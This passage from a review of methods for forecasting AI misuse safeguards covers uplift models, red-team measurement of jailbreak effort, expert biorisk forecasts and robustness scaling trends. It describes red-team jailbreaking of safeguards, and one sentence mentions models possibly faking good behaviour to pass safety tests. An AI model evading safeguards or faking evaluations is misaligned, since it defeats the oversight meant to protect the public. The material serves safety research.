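The audit for unknown faults has had one success, detecting calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. The researchers say it would have found this fault before release, but the fault was fairly common and they already knew about it when they ran the audit. For GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new faults. If the audit catches any fault that appears at least ten times, and their other assumptions hold, this probably rules out new faults more common than about one in 35,000 replies. A fault just below that limit could still occur nearly 300 times in 10 million replies.

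OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, the researchers suggest an approach like the importance sampling described earlier, and a developer could also try extreme-value methods. Neither would help with new kinds of use. If a new model can control a customer's computer and the old one couldn't, replaying more of the old conversations won't test that ability, because none of them contain requests to use it.

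### Forecasting the effect of one mitigation

Deployment simulation forecasts how a model will behave in ordinary use with all its mitigations in place. If the model gives less help with violent crime than the last one did, the forecast doesn't show whether better refusal training or some other change was responsible. To find out, a developer would have to replay the same conversations with and without the mitigation and change nothing else, which the researchers didn't do.

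Suppose a developer replays 200,000 conversations and finds 60 bad replies without a mitigation and 20 with it. The best estimate is that the mitigation prevents two-thirds of bad replies. If the two counts were independent, the 95% interval would be about 45% to 80%, and using the same conversations in both runs would probably narrow it. Some errors in the environment would cancel out between the two runs, as in the comparison between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer would need to include any separate classifiers in the replay. OpenAI's forecasts of unsafe "model-level outputs" for GPT-5.6 Sol probably left them out.

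Paired replays would be least useful for testing safeguards against serious misuse. Very few ordinary conversations include a request for help with a weapon, so a developer might find no bad replies with or without the safeguard. The old conversations also come from a service that already had safeguards, which may have driven some attackers away. And each replay ends after one reply, so it leaves out how a real attacker might reword a refused request and try again. In early experiments, simulating further turns didn't meaningfully improve the researchers' estimates, but those estimates were for ordinary use.

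## Can test results be turned into a forecast of harm?

A developer can estimate expected harm from its safeguard tests, but only by combining the results with estimates of things the tests don't measure, such as how many people will try to misuse the AI model, how long they will keep trying, and how much damage they will do if they succeed. A red team can measure how long it takes to get past a safeguard. Most of the other inputs are expert judgements, so the final figure is much less certain than the test result.

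*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the calculation for an imaginary company that wants to release an AI assistant. In its safety case, the company argues that the assistant, with its safeguards, won't add more than a set amount of expected harm, such as a number of deaths a year. The argument covers only one route to large-scale harm and only its use by novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Experts must first judge that the assistant couldn't push the risk over the limit in any other way.

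Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute helped write the paper to make safeguard tests more useful for decisions. The institute says developers need to know what level of risk a test score corresponds to before they can set a pass mark.

### Effort as the measure of a safeguard

In the example, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. A red team then tries to get answers from the protected assistant. The company scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected assistant would give). It then plots a curve for each tester, showing how the number of requests fulfilled grew with the time spent evading the safeguards.

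The time an attacker needs to get past a safeguard is a better measure of protection here than the share of prompts that get through. A safeguard that fails on 2% of tries is a small obstacle to someone who can make fifty tries in an hour, but a large one to someone who loses their account after three. Measuring hours of effort accounts for this difference, and a developer can compare the result with the time an attacker might be willing to spend.

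Some safeguards, such as account bans, would disrupt the test by leaving testers less time to look for jailbreaks. So the company tells testers when it would have banned them, but doesn't ban them, and adds time to their score. A separate red team works out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. If a new account takes five hours to obtain, four bans add 20 hours to a tester's score. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

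The test also has to account for patching. The imaginary company updates its safeguards every 24 hours, but a tester with a good jailbreak could get every answer in an afternoon. A real novice would take longer because they would have to stop and act on the answers, and experts in the example judge that a novice could use at most three a day. During the test, the company therefore patches every 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first.

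Finally, the company combines the testers' curves into one smooth curve and extends it to estimate how long it would take to get any number of answers. This can involve a lot of extrapolation. If an attacker needs 60 answers and no tester got more than 20, the estimated time depends heavily on the shape of the curve the company chooses.

### From effort to expected harm

Uplift, in this setting, is the increase in expected harm that comes from people having access to the assistant. Clymer and colleagues estimate it with what they call an uplift model. They start from the expected harm in a year, which is the number of attempts, times the damage from each success, times the average chance that an attempt succeeds. In symbols,

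R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage per success. The function p(t) is the chance that someone succeeds after spending time t, and f(t) describes how many attackers are willing to spend each amount of time. The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers.

The company calculates R for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the protected assistant. The uplift is the difference:

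U = R(with safeguards) − R(no AI)

Safeguards enter the calculation by making attackers slower. Suppose a novice with the unprotected assistant makes Q requests a week, so that r requests take r/Q weeks, and the red team's results imply that evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) weeks. Then

p_safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

In words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success as before, but E(r) weeks later.

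The published formula for the risk without AI contains a misprint. It uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, but by the paper's definitions it should use the curve for people with no assistant. With the misprint, any safeguard that slowed attackers down would produce a negative uplift, even if the assistant still helped them a great deal.

Other mitigations can affect different terms in the same equation. Clymer and colleagues point out that better defences in society, such as more secure power grids, would reduce either the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage if it does, without changing the time spent on evasion. A developer could use the uplift model to compare such measures with a better classifier.

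### An example with ten attempts a year

Suppose ten people a year make a serious attempt at some crime. Each has a 10% chance of success if they finish all the steps, and none if they give up earlier. Without AI, the steps take a year, and 5% of attackers persist that long. With an AI assistant that has no safeguards, attackers need 60 answers and get ten a week, so the steps take six weeks and 50% persist. The red team finds that evading the safeguards would add 18 weeks, and experts think 15% of attackers would persist for the full 24 weeks.

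| Situation | Time needed | Attackers who persist | Successes a year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 52 weeks | 5% | 0.05 | – |
| Unprotected assistant | 6 weeks | 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 24 weeks | 15% | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Safeguards become easier to evade | 7 weeks | 45% | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The safeguards cut the uplift from 0.45 to 0.10 successes a year. If each success did $1 billion of damage, the protected assistant would still add $100 million a year in expected harm. In the last row, someone has published a jailbreak that reduces the evasion time from 18 weeks to one, and most of the uplift returns even though the assistant hasn't changed.

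The red team can provide the 18-week figure but not the 15%. If 30% of attackers were willing to spend 24 weeks, the same test result would imply an uplift of 0.25, two and a half times as much. Few people have made such an attempt, and those who gave up early probably left no record, so there is little data to show which percentage is right.

A developer needs fewer guesses to forecast what proportion of the added risk the safeguards remove. In the example they remove 78% of the uplift, and this figure would be the same for any number of attempts a year, chance of success or damage per success, which include some of the hardest quantities to estimate. The figure depends only on the shares of attackers who persist in the first three rows, though those are still uncertain.

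Published red-team results suggest that the scenario in the last row is realistic. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the people who found universal jailbreaks for the older classifiers took an average of 27 hours. If a novice could do the same and then reuse the jailbreak freely, the safeguards would delay them by less than one working week. Most novices would probably take longer or never find one, and the company might patch the jailbreak or ban the account. But a novice could also copy a jailbreak that someone more skilled had posted online.

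### Forecasting one month ahead

The imaginary company keeps testing its safeguards after release. It pays bounties for jailbreaks, and its red team searches the internet for new ones and can buy them on the black market, as a real attacker might. The company promises that if the estimated risk is on track to exceed its limit, it will fix the problem within a month, by restricting access to the assistant if necessary.

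The company therefore needs a forecast as well as an estimate of today's risk. If the risk is just under the limit today and the safeguards collapse tomorrow, the risk could be far over the limit before the company finishes responding. The safety case has to show that the risk would stay acceptable for at least a month after such a collapse.

Clymer and colleagues simulate this worst case. Attackers start at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak makes all the safeguards useless. Anyone partway through an attempt keeps their progress and continues at the speed the unprotected assistant allows. The researchers average the results of many runs. With their illustrative inputs, the risk exceeds the limit about three months after the jailbreak appears, so a one-month response would be fast enough.

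The delay exists because attackers still need time to do the work once they can get the answers. In the ten-attempt example, someone who starts on the day the safeguards collapse needs six weeks. If the company restricts access after four weeks, that person has only 40 of the 60 answers. But someone who already had 30 answers would need only three more weeks and finish before the company acted.

The three-month figure depends on the chosen inputs, and the simulation may be too optimistic because the researchers assume that a jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt. A well-publicised one might attract more. If the jailbreak in the last row of the table also doubled the number of attempts, and the newcomers were just as persistent, the uplift would be 0.85 instead of 0.40. On the other hand, the pseudo-code in the paper's appendix double-counts the progress an attacker made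 before the jailbreak. If the actual simulation does the same, it overstates the risk.

A bigger problem is that the company may not notice the jailbreak straight away. In the safety case, the company commits to a correction within a month of identifying the danger, but the three months start when the jailbreak appears. If attackers used it secretly for ten weeks, a month-long response would come too late. Bounties and black-market purchases would help only with jailbreaks that are for sale.

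The one-month figure is also arbitrary, as Clymer and colleagues say. It would be much too long if an attacker could do serious harm within days of getting a jailbreak. They leave such fast threats as an open problem.

The researchers still prefer frequent testing with a short forecast to occasional testing with a long one. A company that tests its safeguards only occasionally has to extend the effort curves across the gap between tests, and they consider this hard enough that continuous testing is generally the right approach.

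Suppose the time needed to evade the safeguards, now 18 weeks, is expected to shrink by 10% a month as attackers learn, but could shrink by 20%. A company that tests continuously and needs a month to respond has to forecast one month ahead, when evasion would take 16.2 weeks at the slower rate or 14.4 at the faster one. A company with the same response time that tests every six months has to forecast seven months ahead, when evasion would take 8.6 weeks at the slower rate or 3.8 at the faster one. The uncertainty about the rate hardly matters for the first company but could decide the outcome for the second.

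### How well the assumptions hold

The uplift model rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues accept that some are false, but argue that a developer can choose the model's inputs so that the resulting errors lead to overestimates of the risk. This approach works better for some assumptions than for others.

They assume that a novice needs at least two weeks to succeed, makes a fixed number of requests a day, and would gain nothing from making more. A developer can be cautious about the number of requests by setting it as high as is plausible. The two-week minimum restricts the argument to slower threats, so the developer would need a different argument for a crime that somebody could commit after a few questions.

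The number of attempts a year is also fixed, and the attempts are independent of each other and spread evenly over the year. A lack of independence wouldn't by itself change the expected number of successes, but it could change their timing. If many attackers rely on the same jailbreak, there may be years with no successes and then several in one month, which an annual average wouldn't show. Attackers who learn from each other would also be more likely to succeed, so the average would be too low.

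Another assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes, but it could also make successful attacks more harmful. If the protected assistant's advice doubled the damage of each success in the ten-attempt example, the uplift would rise from 0.10 to the equivalent of 0.25 ordinary successes. The developer could use a higher damage figure to be safe, but somebody would have to decide how much higher.

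The most questionable assumption is that attackers will make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant. A real attacker who can't get one answer might find it in a library or ask a rival company's assistant, so the safeguards would delay them less than the red team measured. But the test is also harder on the safeguards than a real attack in one respect, because testers can start with the easiest requests while a real attacker needs answers in a useful order. It's unclear which effect is larger.

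Choosing cautious inputs can inflate the risk estimate, because the safety margins multiply. If a developer doubles each of five estimates to be safe and then multiplies them together, the resulting risk figure is 32 times as high. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations of this sort could be "crying wolf" and burden companies for no reason.

The safety case also needs many separate claims to be true, and for several of them the main evidence is "expert assessment". Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that high confidence in a safety case's conclusion requires extremely high confidence in each part. If an argument needs ten independent claims and each is 95% likely, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. This isn't an estimate of how likely the safety case is to fail, because its claims aren't independent and some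 errors would be harmless. But a developer shouldn't assume that the conclusion is likely to be true just because each claim is.

At least one of the claims has become harder to defend since May 2025. Clymer and colleagues argued that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. Apollo Research's doubts about its own tests of GPT-6 Astra make that less certain for newer models. The second reason Clymer and colleagues gave, that a model is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices cause mass harm, still seems sound.

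Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They think it is generally better than no model, but advise caution when a safety case is sensitive to its details. Both points seem right. The absolute figure for harm could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but a developer can still use the calculation to find out which inputs matter most and roughly how quickly it would have to respond to a failure.

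### Other attempts to put a number on the risk

The non-profit SaferAI, which assessed the companies' safety policies, has built more detailed risk models but left out safeguards. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cover nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. For each, they multiply the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. To estimate the chance of success, they break the attack down into steps, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it, all of which must succeed.

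They then estimate how each factor changes when attackers have AI systems that can solve progressively harder problems in two cybersecurity benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Every estimate has a range, and a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws values from these ranges to produce a range for the total harm. Errors compound here too. If the success rates for ten steps are each 10% too high, the estimated chance of a successful attack is about 2.6 times too high.

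Murray and colleagues found that the AI systems available in late 2025 increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Systems able to do every task in the benchmarks would increase it much further. In the other two scenarios, government espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated harm fell. The researchers think this is partly because of an assumption that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because the estimated ranges were too narrow to include some of the worst outcomes.

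Those two results came from a language model that the researchers had told to play various cybersecurity experts. They asked human experts about only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, because asking them is slow and expensive. For that scenario, the humans' estimates of the increase in harm could be more than ten times the language model's. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

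The calculations assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's capabilities. Murray and colleagues justify this by pointing out that people could still jailbreak the leading models, so a determined attacker could probably get most of what they wanted. They suggest that a later version could multiply by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access, and they expect this factor to matter more as safeguards improve.

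This would be simpler than an effort curve, but the probability should multiply only the uplift, not the whole risk, because attackers who can't get past the safeguards may go back to working without AI. In the ten-attempt example, the safeguards are equivalent to an access probability of about 22% (0.22 × 0.45 ≈ 0.10), which rises to 89% after the jailbreak. A developer who had treated the 22% as fixed could not have predicted this change, whereas one with an effort curve could at least have calculated the effect of faster evasion.

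*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar equation to compare different companies' risk thresholds. It represents mitigations with a single multiplier that depends on how the company releases the model. The multiplier is 1 for a service open to the public and less than 1 for one limited to trusted customers. It can be more than 1 for published weights, since users can strip out the protections. A public service gets a 1 whether it has excellent classifiers or none, so the multiplier is more useful for comparing forms of access than for judging a safeguard.

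Worldwide harm from cybercrime without AI has been estimated at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Suppose AI added 1% to this. The extra harm would be $5 billion, or between $1 billion and $10 billion across that interval. If limiting access to trusted customers reduced the extra harm to between 10% and 60% of its original size, the range would run from $100 million to $6 billion. That sixtyfold range is too wide for most decisions, and it doesn't include any uncertainty about the 1%.

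Anterola and colleagues present their values as illustrations, and say that their evidence is strongest for the total harm from cybercrime and weakest for the effect of release conditions. That effect is the part of the calculation that a mitigation forecast needs most. They suggest replacing these guesses with audited measurements of how well safeguards perform, which would include red-team results like those Clymer and colleagues use.

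For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any number. Kim and Potluri (2025), however, in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, estimate the chance that someone could follow an AI model's instructions successfully and multiply it by the casualties from past attacks. The calculation has no separate term for safeguards, so a classifier or an account ban would affect the score only if someone added it. For one biological agent, their automated method gave a 1.18% chance of success, while two human raters with doctoral-level training gave 16.5%. Kim and Potluri say their scores are only order-of-magnitude estimates, but these two results differ by more than a factor of ten.

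## How good are expert forecasts of what safeguards achieve?

Experts have estimated how far safeguards would reduce the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic, but nobody can yet check those estimates. The closest check is a laboratory trial that measured how much AI helps novices do biology, but it didn't test a safeguard. Most forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed, especially among the novices who had AI. People with a good forecasting record were more accurate than virologists, though the difference could be due to chance.

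### Why agreement gives no size of effect

In 2024, researchers were still mostly asking whether mitigations would help, not how much. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk, including the risk from biological and other weapons. Depending on the risk, 51–84% agreed that filtering a model's inputs and outputs would be effective, and 70–91% agreed that sharing information about safety incidents would be.

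These percentages show how many experts think a measure is effective, not how much harm they expect it to prevent. Suppose all ten members of a panel think a filter would cut some risk by 5%, and all of them call that effective, so agreement is 100%. If six members think a different filter would cut the risk by 90% and the other four think it is useless, agreement is only 60%, but the average expected cut is 54%. A developer who chose the filter with the most agreement would pick the much weaker one.

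The survey's design probably also raised agreement. Uuk and colleagues selected the measures partly because experts had recommended similar ones before. They acknowledge an assumption that the law would require the measures, companies would carry them out well, and competent regulators would oversee them. That assumption excludes many of the ways a mitigation can fail.

### Numbers for an epidemic

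*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, did ask for magnitudes. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that would kill more than 100,000 people.

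The researchers then asked how the answer would change if AI reached various levels of ability. These included matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting experiments, and enabling 10% or 50% of non-experts to make living influenza virus.

For the influenza scenario, the researchers also asked about two sets of mitigations. In one, the most advanced models had to be proprietary, with closed weights and safeguards against jailbreaking. In the other, major economies required companies that make custom DNA and other nucleic acids to screen their customers and orders.

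| Scenario | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No special assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches top virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with both sets of mitigations | 0.4% |

With both sets of mitigations, the forecast also fell to about 0.3% in the 10% scenario. The superforecasters gave similar answers about AI's abilities and expected the mitigations to reduce the risk substantially.

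On these medians, the mitigations would remove 68% of the total risk and 89% of the risk that AI had added. But the change in the median can differ from the change a typical expert expects. If three experts' forecasts fell from 0.5% to 0.4%, from 1.25% to 1.2%, and from 3% to 0.2%, the median forecast would fall from 1.25% to 0.4%, as in the real study, but the median of the three experts' percentage reductions would be only 20%.

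The experts may also have disagreed widely. The institute's chart of the capability forecasts gives a 95% interval for each median, which shows how precisely the sample measures the middle opinion, not how far apart the opinions are. When the institute later asked 77 people a similar question, the median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of them said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher.

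### What the forecasts take for granted

The 0.4% forecast assumes that companies already have safeguards and governments already require screening. The institute's summary doesn't specify how hard the safeguards are to beat, so respondents may have had to imagine this themselves. One might picture a model that nobody can jailbreak, and another something like the older classifiers that skilled testers broke in an average of 27 hours.

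A developer also needs to know how likely the mitigations are to work. Call that chance p, and suppose for simplicity that they either work as the median expert imagined or do nothing at all:

risk = p × 0.4% + (1 − p) × 1.25%

If p is 90%, the risk is about 0.5%. If p is 50%, it is about 0.8%, nearly three times the baseline. The mitigation forecast is p, and the 0.4% contains no information about it.

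The 0.4% is also a forecast for all the safeguards combined, so an AI company can't credit the whole reduction to its own classifiers. A DNA supplier that refuses a suspicious order, for example, might stop an attacker who has already got every answer they need from an AI model.

Other changes may come with the condition. A government that requires screening might also spend more on detecting outbreaks, or might have acted because of a recent attack. A respondent who accounts for these changes can give a good forecast for that world, but it won't be an estimate of what the mitigations do by themselves.

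Even the conditional forecasts are open to some doubt. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, the median respondent thought AI wouldn't match the top virologists until after 2030. The researchers then tested this and found that AI already had. If the experts' conditional forecast was right, the risk for 2028 should now have been closer to 1.5%. Yet the 77 people surveyed later, after the institute had published this finding, still gave a median of 0.3%. They were a different group, and they may have expected safeguards to hold the risk down or been unaware of the finding. But people may also exaggerate how much they would change their minds.

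A larger survey in late 2025 asked about mitigations in much vaguer terms. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers.

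The experts estimated the risks under business as usual and again with "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address them. The average estimate fell from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from about 17% to 7% for competition between developers. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

These figures give the size of the reductions, but nobody can say which mitigations they apply to. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they worried that details such as a share of GDP would bias the answers. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. They also can't tell whether the risks with the largest reductions were the easiest to mitigate or just had the most room to fall. A developer couldn't use the nine-point fall for weapons and cyberattacks to decide whether to build another classifier.

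The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey questions on major AI risks varied the speed of AI progress but not the mitigations. In its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Their estimates therefore already include some mitigation, so subtracting the effect of a new safeguard could count the same protection twice.

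### A check from the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with all the equipment they needed but no human guidance. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a stand-in virus.

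The researchers used models without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what AI could add with that protection off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Thirty superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the trial's results before they knew them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the predictions with the outcome. The table also includes the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned the trial. Its last column divides the success rate with AI by the rate without it.

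| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median forecast for the group with AI was about five times too high. The superforecasters' median was about three times too high, the virologists' was nearly eight times too high, and the biosecurity experts' was between the two.

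The superforecasters' advantage over the experts is plausible but far from settled. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasts to see how much the ranking depended on who took part, the order of the three groups stayed the same in more than three-quarters of the samples.

The forecasters' accuracy also depends on what they were predicting. The virologists greatly overestimated how often novices would succeed overall, but they predicted the smallest proportional effect from AI, and that prediction was the closest to the result. The proportional effect may matter more than the overall success rate for forecasting safeguards, since a safeguard can only remove what AI adds.

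The trial didn't measure the ratio precisely, because so few people succeeded. The 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI making success about a quarter as likely or more than twice as likely. Forecasters who expected AI to double the success rate could still be right about the ratio, although they were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, two of which were outside the core sequence. About 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without AI. Hong and colleagues pooled the data across tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it's weaker evidence than the main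 comparison.

AI seems to help novices more when the work is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours with AI models and found substantial gains. With AI, the novices beat expert scores on several tests, though the models alone often did even better. A forecaster who knew only these results could easily have overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory trial.

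This could distort a forecast of how well a safeguard works. In the influenza scenario, the mitigations lower annual risk by 0.85 percentage points because respondents assumed that AI enables half of all non-experts to make the virus. If AI helps far fewer people, even a perfect safeguard prevents much less harm. However, the models have improved since mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

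### Do experts or generalists do better?

The superforecasters' lead in the laboratory trial doesn't carry over to every kind of question. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks and related short-term developments. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

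The experts did better on AI progress, though both groups underestimated it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the scores AI models later achieved.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
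| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The superforecasters were more sceptical of AI than the experts in both studies. This hurt their forecasts of how fast test scores would rise but helped them predict how many novices would succeed in a laboratory. Their better result in the trial might reflect general caution about AI more than a better understanding of laboratory work. It's hard to say which group would do better on safeguards, because a forecaster has to judge both the safeguard and the attackers trying to get round it.

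Participants at the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that meaningful estimates require experts with deep knowledge of both AI development and the relevant field, and that such experts are rare. In the July 2025 study, 27 of the 46 experts had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. That experience would help them judge what an attacker could do with a harmful answer, but not how often a classifier would let one through.

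Experts with the right knowledge may lack the time to make all the estimates a model needs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al.) needed 50 estimates from each expert for one ransomware scenario, with a range and reasons for each estimate. Adding several safeguards to the model would require many more.

### How the trial changed the risk estimates

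Three months after their first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results and asked again about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

This is a small change given how wrong most of them had been about the trial, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, and many of those wouldn't involve novices or AI. The forecasters may also have expected the models available in 2028 to be much more helpful than those in the trial.

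Even the most accurate forecasters disagreed about the risk. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 who had best forecast the trial, judged by 12 questions with known answers. Before seeing the results, this group had a median risk estimate of 0.18%, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.01% to about 0.7%. The full panel's estimates were much closer together in the second survey. By then, the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the results, so some may have moved towards the group instead of responding to the evidence.

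The panel's median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. This gives a rough way to convert a safeguard's effect on novices into an effect on harm. A safeguard that cut the success rate from 25% back to 5% would prevent four-fifths of the successes, but on these forecasts it would remove only a little over half of the risk.

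The forecasters didn't expect so large an effect soon. Their median prediction was that 7% of people with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Researchers could test a safeguard directly by adding a third group whose models kept their safety classifiers on. But if 7% of people succeeded with unprotected models and 5% succeeded without AI, a trial of this size would have little chance of detecting the difference, let alone measuring how much of it the safeguard removed.

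## Does evidence from today's models carry over to the next one?

A developer can't test safeguards on a model it hasn't trained yet, so it has to extrapolate from the models it has. It can look for a trend across models of different sizes, track results from one released generation to the next, or check for early signs in smaller or partly trained versions of the new model.

All of these have produced some useful evidence, but none offers a tested way to forecast how well a mitigation will work on the next model. The published trends are short and inconsistent. A mitigation can also work less well on a new model even when most of that model's other safety results improve, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra.

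### Larger models

Comparing models of different sizes gives the cleanest evidence, because researchers can keep the training method much the same. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared models from about 8 million to 14 billion parameters. Most were classifiers for simple tasks such as recognising spam. The researchers used automated attacks to make the models give wrong answers.

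Size alone didn't reliably make models harder to attack. When the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On the spam task, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. A developer who had looked only at film reviews would have made a much more hopeful forecast than one who had looked only at spam.

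The pattern was more regular once the researchers trained the models on examples of attacks. Five rounds of this training cut the attack success rate on several tasks from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing power to reach the same robustness.

Attackers can buy more computing power too, so Howe and colleagues estimated how much an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender uses more for training. At every model size, when the defender doubled its computing power, the attacker could keep up by less than doubling its own. Suppose the attacker needs 1.5 times as much each time the defender doubles. After ten doublings, the defender uses about 1,000 times as much as it did at the start, but the attacker needs only 58 times its own starting amount. An attacker who had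 also doubled ten times would have nearly 18 times the computing power they needed.

The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. If that continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more resources than defending it. But this projection extends beyond every model in the study and covers only one kind of defence. Larger models kept most of the protection they gained from training when the researchers changed the attack slightly, but no size of model reliably kept it when they changed the attack more. A trend measured against current attacks may therefore be a poor guide to how well the defence will work against future ones.

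### Released generations

A developer may change the training data, the model's design and the safeguards all at once between releases. This makes the trend across releases harder to interpret, but also closer to what the developer wants to forecast.

The best-known figures come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. On the earlier system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. On the later one, this took over seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

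Two results are too few to show whether this is a trend. If effort rose fortyfold again, the next system would take an expert about 280 hours, or seven working weeks. If the improvement was a one-off gain from adding more layers of safeguards, the next system might take seven hours again.

The result also depends on which system and which kind of misuse a forecaster picks. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies reports that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

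More capable models weren't much better protected. AISI compared models' scores on a standard capability test with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). This is consistent with the finding that larger models learn more from each round of safety training, because companies differ in how much safety training they do and what other safeguards they add. AISI concludes that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on the effort and resources a company puts into it.

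A forecast for the next generation is therefore partly a forecast of the company's own budget and priorities. The company is in a good position to predict those, but outsiders aren't. The forecast must also allow for attackers, whose methods, as Davies points out, become more sophisticated as defences improve.

### A forecast from three generations

Suppose a developer runs the same test on three generations of its models and finds that the safeguards fail 8%, 3% and 2% of the time. The developer assumes that each generation cuts the failure rate by about the same proportion, so it fits a straight line to the logarithms of the rates.

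| Generation | Measured failure rate | Rate on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 7.3% |
| 2 | 3% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 2% | 1.8% |
| 4 | – | 0.9% |

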